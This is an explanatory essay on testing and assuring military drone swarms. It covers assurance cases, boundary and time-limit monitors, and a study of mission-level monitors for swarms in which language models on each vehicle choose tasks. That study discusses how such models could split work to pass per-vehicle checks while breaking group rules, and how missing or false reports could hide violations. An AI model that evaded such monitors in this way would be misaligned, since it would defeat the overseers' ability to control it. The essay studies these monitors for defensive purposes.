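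Hegseth has also changed the organizations responsible for drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a new manager for uncrewed systems, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a December memo about a proposed command for autonomous warfare. A permanent organization could make swarm testing more consistent if it has its own testers as well as deadlines.

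The Pentagon has a problem with delay. GAO found that the expected time to deliver first capabilities averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapons programs, up from ten years across 82 programs in a 2019 review. Small drones may be obsolete long before then. Replicator's planners intended to replace each design much sooner than they would a large, expensive system such as an aircraft carrier. In 2023 the analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House hearing that the normal acquisition system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited circumstances.

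GAO replies that people often blame testing for problems that began earlier, when programs made optimistic assumptions about how a weapon would perform. Tests then show that those assumptions were wrong. GAO also agrees with part of the Pentagon's complaint, because testing that starts late does little to speed up development. GAO wants testers to start sooner so that developers can fix faults while changes are still cheap.

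In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to modernize its test facilities, simplify testing requirements and reduce oversight of testing. GAO had already sent its draft to the Pentagon, so it did not assess the order's effects. Better facilities and simpler requirements could help a swarm program, which needs many flights in a short time. Reducing oversight also saves time but doesn't produce any of the missing evidence.

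GAO's recommendations on when to test seem right for swarms, but they do not solve the harder problem of how much testing is enough for software that changes every month. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge initiative, which has a 90-day target, will have to decide that for each package it delivers.

### An assurance case for one boundary

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a given use, with its evidence and assumptions stated. It helps officials judge whether the evidence is enough. The claim "The swarm is safe" is too vague because no observation would clearly disprove it. The table shows a small case, with illustrative figures, for 50 quadcopters that have to stay inside a cleared area 2 kilometers square.

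| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a flight of up to 20 minutes, with wind of up to 10 meters per second, no drone comes down outside the area. |
| Argument | Each drone has a monitor that stops its motors at an inner line. The line is far enough from the edge that the drone lands before reaching it. |
| Evidence | A proof about the monitor's code, reaction times from a hardware rig, drop tests in strong wind, and full-swarm flights in which testers order the drones to leave. |
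| Assumptions | Position errors stay below 5 meters, the wind stays within its limit, and the monitor works even if the main computer fails. |
| What would defeat it | A drone lands outside the area, or a measurement contradicts one of the assumptions. |

To place the inner line, engineers add up everything that could carry a drone past it:

$$M = e + v(t_c + t_r) + d$$

Here *M* is the distance needed between the inner line and the edge, *e* is the largest position error and *v* is the highest speed over the ground. The monitor checks the drone's position every *t*₍c₎ seconds and needs *t*₍r₎ seconds to stop the motors. The last term, *d*, is how far the drone can travel while it falls.

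A drone that flies at 10 meters per second with a 10-meter-per-second wind behind it covers 20 meters each second. If the monitor checks every half second and needs another half second to act, the drone travels up to 20 meters before its motors stop. Suppose that in drop tests it lands within 120 meters of the point where the motors stop. Adding 5 meters for position error gives a margin of 145 meters on every side. If the cleared area is a square 2 kilometers on each side, the swarm can use only a 1.71-kilometer square inside it, or 73% of the area.

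The last row of the table matters most in daily testing. If a log shows a position error of 6 meters, the argument no longer holds, even if every drone landed well inside the area. An ordinary test report might record that flight as a success. In Melbourne, a written case for the drone show would have assumed wind below 8 meters per second at show height. The crew had already recorded a gust of 15 meters per second at ground level, which should have invalidated that assumption before takeoff.

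### Building a case for emergent behavior

The boundary case covers a single hazard. AERoS, a method that Abeywickrama and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to help a team build a wider case for the emergent behavior of a robot swarm. It adapts an existing method for machine learning and has six stages:

1. Define the swarm's task, its surroundings and the hazards that its group behavior could create.
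2. Turn those hazards into safety requirements that the team can check.
3. Collect the data needed to develop and test the behavior.
4. Develop the rules for individual robots that should produce the desired group behavior.
5. Verify the resulting behavior against the requirements.
6. Deploy the swarm and check that the requirements still hold in its real surroundings.

Each stage produces evidence for the assurance case, and the team returns to an earlier stage if it finds a problem in a later one. In the first stage of the 50-drone example, the team might identify a hazard in which one drone has a bad position fix and its neighbors follow it toward the edge. In the second, the team might require that no more than two drones reach the inner line in any flight. A flight in which 20 drones reached it would then fail, even if the monitors kept all 20 inside the area.

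The AERoS paper uses a swarm of robots that store and retrieve coats in a public cloakroom as its example. The example shows that the AERoS stages can organize assurance work, but not that they find every hazard. A cloakroom has walls, a flat floor and no opponent, and its robots can usually stop where they are. A team using AERoS for drones would also have to account for hazards such as jamming, wind and falling aircraft.

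AERoS identifies the evidence a team needs, and a testing framework can help the team divide the work of collecting it. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) recommends many cheap tests of individual components, then fewer, more realistic tests as the components are combined. Testing continues after deployment, and the results feed into the next version.

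Covering arrays are one suggested way to test how components interact. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any group of factors of a chosen size. With ten factors that each have two settings, such as strong or weak wind, testing every combination takes 1,024 runs, but covering every combination for any two factors takes only six. Those six runs could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. They could also miss a failure that happens only some of the time, even under the right conditions, so a team would repeat each run.

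If a swarm's 50 drones are interchangeable, testers don't need 50 trials to see what happens when each one loses its radio. Lanus and colleagues propose research on tools that skip such redundant tests. But cheap drones are never quite identical, and a drone in the middle of a formation may influence more neighbors than one at the edge. It would be reasonable to test at least one drone in each kind of position.

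Lanus and colleagues illustrate the framework with a hypothetical satellite network and say it needs testing on other systems. They also leave open whether results from low-level tests can predict the success of the whole mission, which is the question on which swarms most need guidance. Flocks can oscillate even when every drone has passed its own tests, which is good reason to doubt that such predictions would hold for swarms.

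### From good behavior to containment

The boundary case does not require predicting how the flock will behave, because each monitor acts on one drone regardless of what its neighbors do. The claim still holds if the swarm splits or oscillates. This is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides the main controller when a safety limit is about to be broken. The case therefore argues that the monitors contain the swarm's bad behavior, rather than that the swarm behaves well. The eight quadrotors that compared reachable sets and stopped before a collision used the same principle.

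A swarm could have three such monitors, each with its own weakness:

| Monitor | When it ends the flight | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The drone reaches the inner line | False position data |
| Time limit | The permitted time runs out | A faulty clock, or a limit long enough for the drone to travel far |
| Abort | The operator sends a stop order | Jamming or a broken radio |

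The first two monitors match the directive's requirement that a weapon stop, or request further input, if it can't finish within the intended time and area. Each also provides some backup if the other fails. For example, the time limit still works if an opponent jams the operator's signal and sends false navigation data.

But the claim is much weaker in that situation. At 20 meters per second, a drone can travel 24 kilometers in 20 minutes. The team could instead use a two-minute countdown that restarts whenever the drone confirms its position from landmarks or receives a valid signal from the operator. A drone that gets neither could travel 2.4 kilometers before its motors stop, and drift a little farther as it falls. The 2-kilometer area would still be too small, so the team would have to clear more land or limit its claim to flights without such interference.

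An opponent could also use the countdown to bring down the swarm, because two minutes of effective jamming and poor visibility could stop every drone. The user may accept this risk with expendable drones, but it would be much harder to accept with 50 aircraft that cost $1 million each. Cheap drones are therefore easier to contain, because the team can set strict limits and tolerate false alarms.

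Containment can also reduce the cost of testing. Testing for coordination failures requires flying the whole swarm, but testers can trigger a boundary monitor on one drone at a time. Even if every activation destroyed a $5,000 drone, 300 activations would cost $1.5 million in aircraft, less than half the aircraft cost of the 300 full-swarm flights discussed earlier. The tests would also take far less time. Some full-swarm tests would still be necessary, because heavy message traffic might slow the computer that runs the monitor. Running the monitor on a separate processor would reduce that risk.

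A monitor's action needs as much attention as its trigger. Stopping the motors is simple and does not depend on neighboring drones, but it drops the drone onto whatever is below. Turning back spares the drone but may send it into the path of another, as could have happened in Melbourne. Testers therefore need to trigger the monitors one at a time and also on many drones at once over an empty area.

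All the drones will usually run the same monitor, so a single fault in it could cause failures across the swarm. The monitor is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and formally proving its code correct is more realistic than proving how 50 drones will behave. The proof would still depend on correct position data.

### Monitoring a swarm directed by language models

Some limits apply to the swarm as a whole and can't be checked on any single drone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) considers reconnaissance swarms in which a language model on each vehicle interprets orders and chooses tasks, while conventional software controls its movement. The models could divide a task in a way that keeps every vehicle within its own limits but breaks a rule for the mission.

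One example is a limit on radio traffic. Each vehicle may send up to 500 bytes, and the whole group may send 900. If four vehicles send 300 bytes each, all four pass their individual checks, but the group has sent 1,200. The framework therefore has monitors for each vehicle, each squad and the whole mission.

The mission monitor checks separately whether the swarm broke a rule and whether the evidence is complete. Each report has an identifier, so a gap in the identifiers reveals a missing report, and a separate clock shows when a vehicle has stopped reporting. If missing reports could hide a violation, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of an all-clear. This distinction would be useful for any swarm under jamming, whether or not it uses language models.

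Kekatos and colleagues tested the framework only in simulation. The main mission had three aircraft and one ground vehicle, and they also ran it with four simulated copters using ArduPilot software. They tested four kinds of mission rule with all reports arriving, with one report lost and with one vehicle jammed. Across these tests, an ordinary central monitor gave nine false all-clears, while the new monitor gave none. They repeated one of the scenarios with up to 100 simulated platforms and again found no false all-clears.

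A monitor that always answered "unknown" would also never give a false all-clear, so that zero has to be weighed against how often the monitor raises unnecessary doubts. When the team set it to flag a vehicle after two seconds of silence, it raised about 2.9 false flags per mission. With a ten-second limit, it raised none but took about nine seconds to notice jamming, long enough for a drone flying at 10 meters per second to travel about 90 meters. The team considered five seconds the best compromise, with about one false flag every two missions.

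The framework also lacks a full proof that its rules for combining verdicts are sound. Kekatos and colleagues leave that proof, along with larger physical trials, to future work. They give a partial argument for violations that a fixed set of recorded events can establish and later events can't cancel. For example, a single reliable record can show that a drone crossed a boundary. Their main design also assumes that vehicles report their own actions truthfully, so a drone with a faulty position sensor could send a complete but incorrect set of reports.

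These monitors report a violation but do not take control, unlike run-time assurance systems that switch to a safe controller. If an operator takes ten seconds to read a warning and respond, a drone flying at 10 meters per second will travel another 100 meters. A swarm that uses the framework would still need boundary and time-limit monitors on each drone.

### Do expendable drones merit lighter assurance?

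Expendable drones can seem to need less testing than expensive aircraft. Spending years proving that a $5,000 drone rarely crashes would waste money when the user already expects to lose some on every mission. In wartime, the delay may also lead to deaths. If the alternative to a swarm is a foot patrol, waiting a year for more trials could be more dangerous than using an imperfect swarm now.

This argument is weak because it treats the loss of the drone as the only harm. A 1-kilogram drone falling at 20 meters per second hits the ground with 200 joules of energy, whatever it cost. In Orlando, one of about 500 drones in a light show injured a child. An armed swarm that attacks the wrong place can kill bystanders or friendly soldiers.

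Low prices can increase the total risk because they allow more flights. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone on each flight. Three hundred missions of 50 drones make 15,000 drone flights, which gives about a 14% chance of at least one injury. For a 50-drone mission to be as safe as a mission by one larger aircraft, each drone has to be about 50 times less likely to hurt someone than the larger aircraft.

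Unreliable swarms can also harm the people who depend on them. Soldiers may advance because a swarm is supposed to be watching the area ahead. If all the drones leave to recharge at once, as they did in the Army's simulated search, the soldiers have no warning of danger, even though no drones have been lost.

The directive supports distinguishing between these kinds of harm. It requires testing to a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended attack, and it makes no exception for cheap weapons. A program could reasonably accept a high rate of motor failures while demanding strong evidence that no drone leaves the cleared area. It could also shorten the tests for missions over empty land or sea and keep longer ones for missions near people. Urgent need may justify accepting more risk, but the person who accepts it should know which tests the team skipped and who could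 be hurt.

Containment settles much of the dispute when the area inside the boundary is empty, because poor coordination there endangers no one. Near a town or a friendly unit, people may be inside the boundary, and a monitor that only keeps the drones from leaving does not protect them. For those missions, the team still needs evidence of how the swarm itself behaves, and the drones' low price does not justify accepting less evidence.
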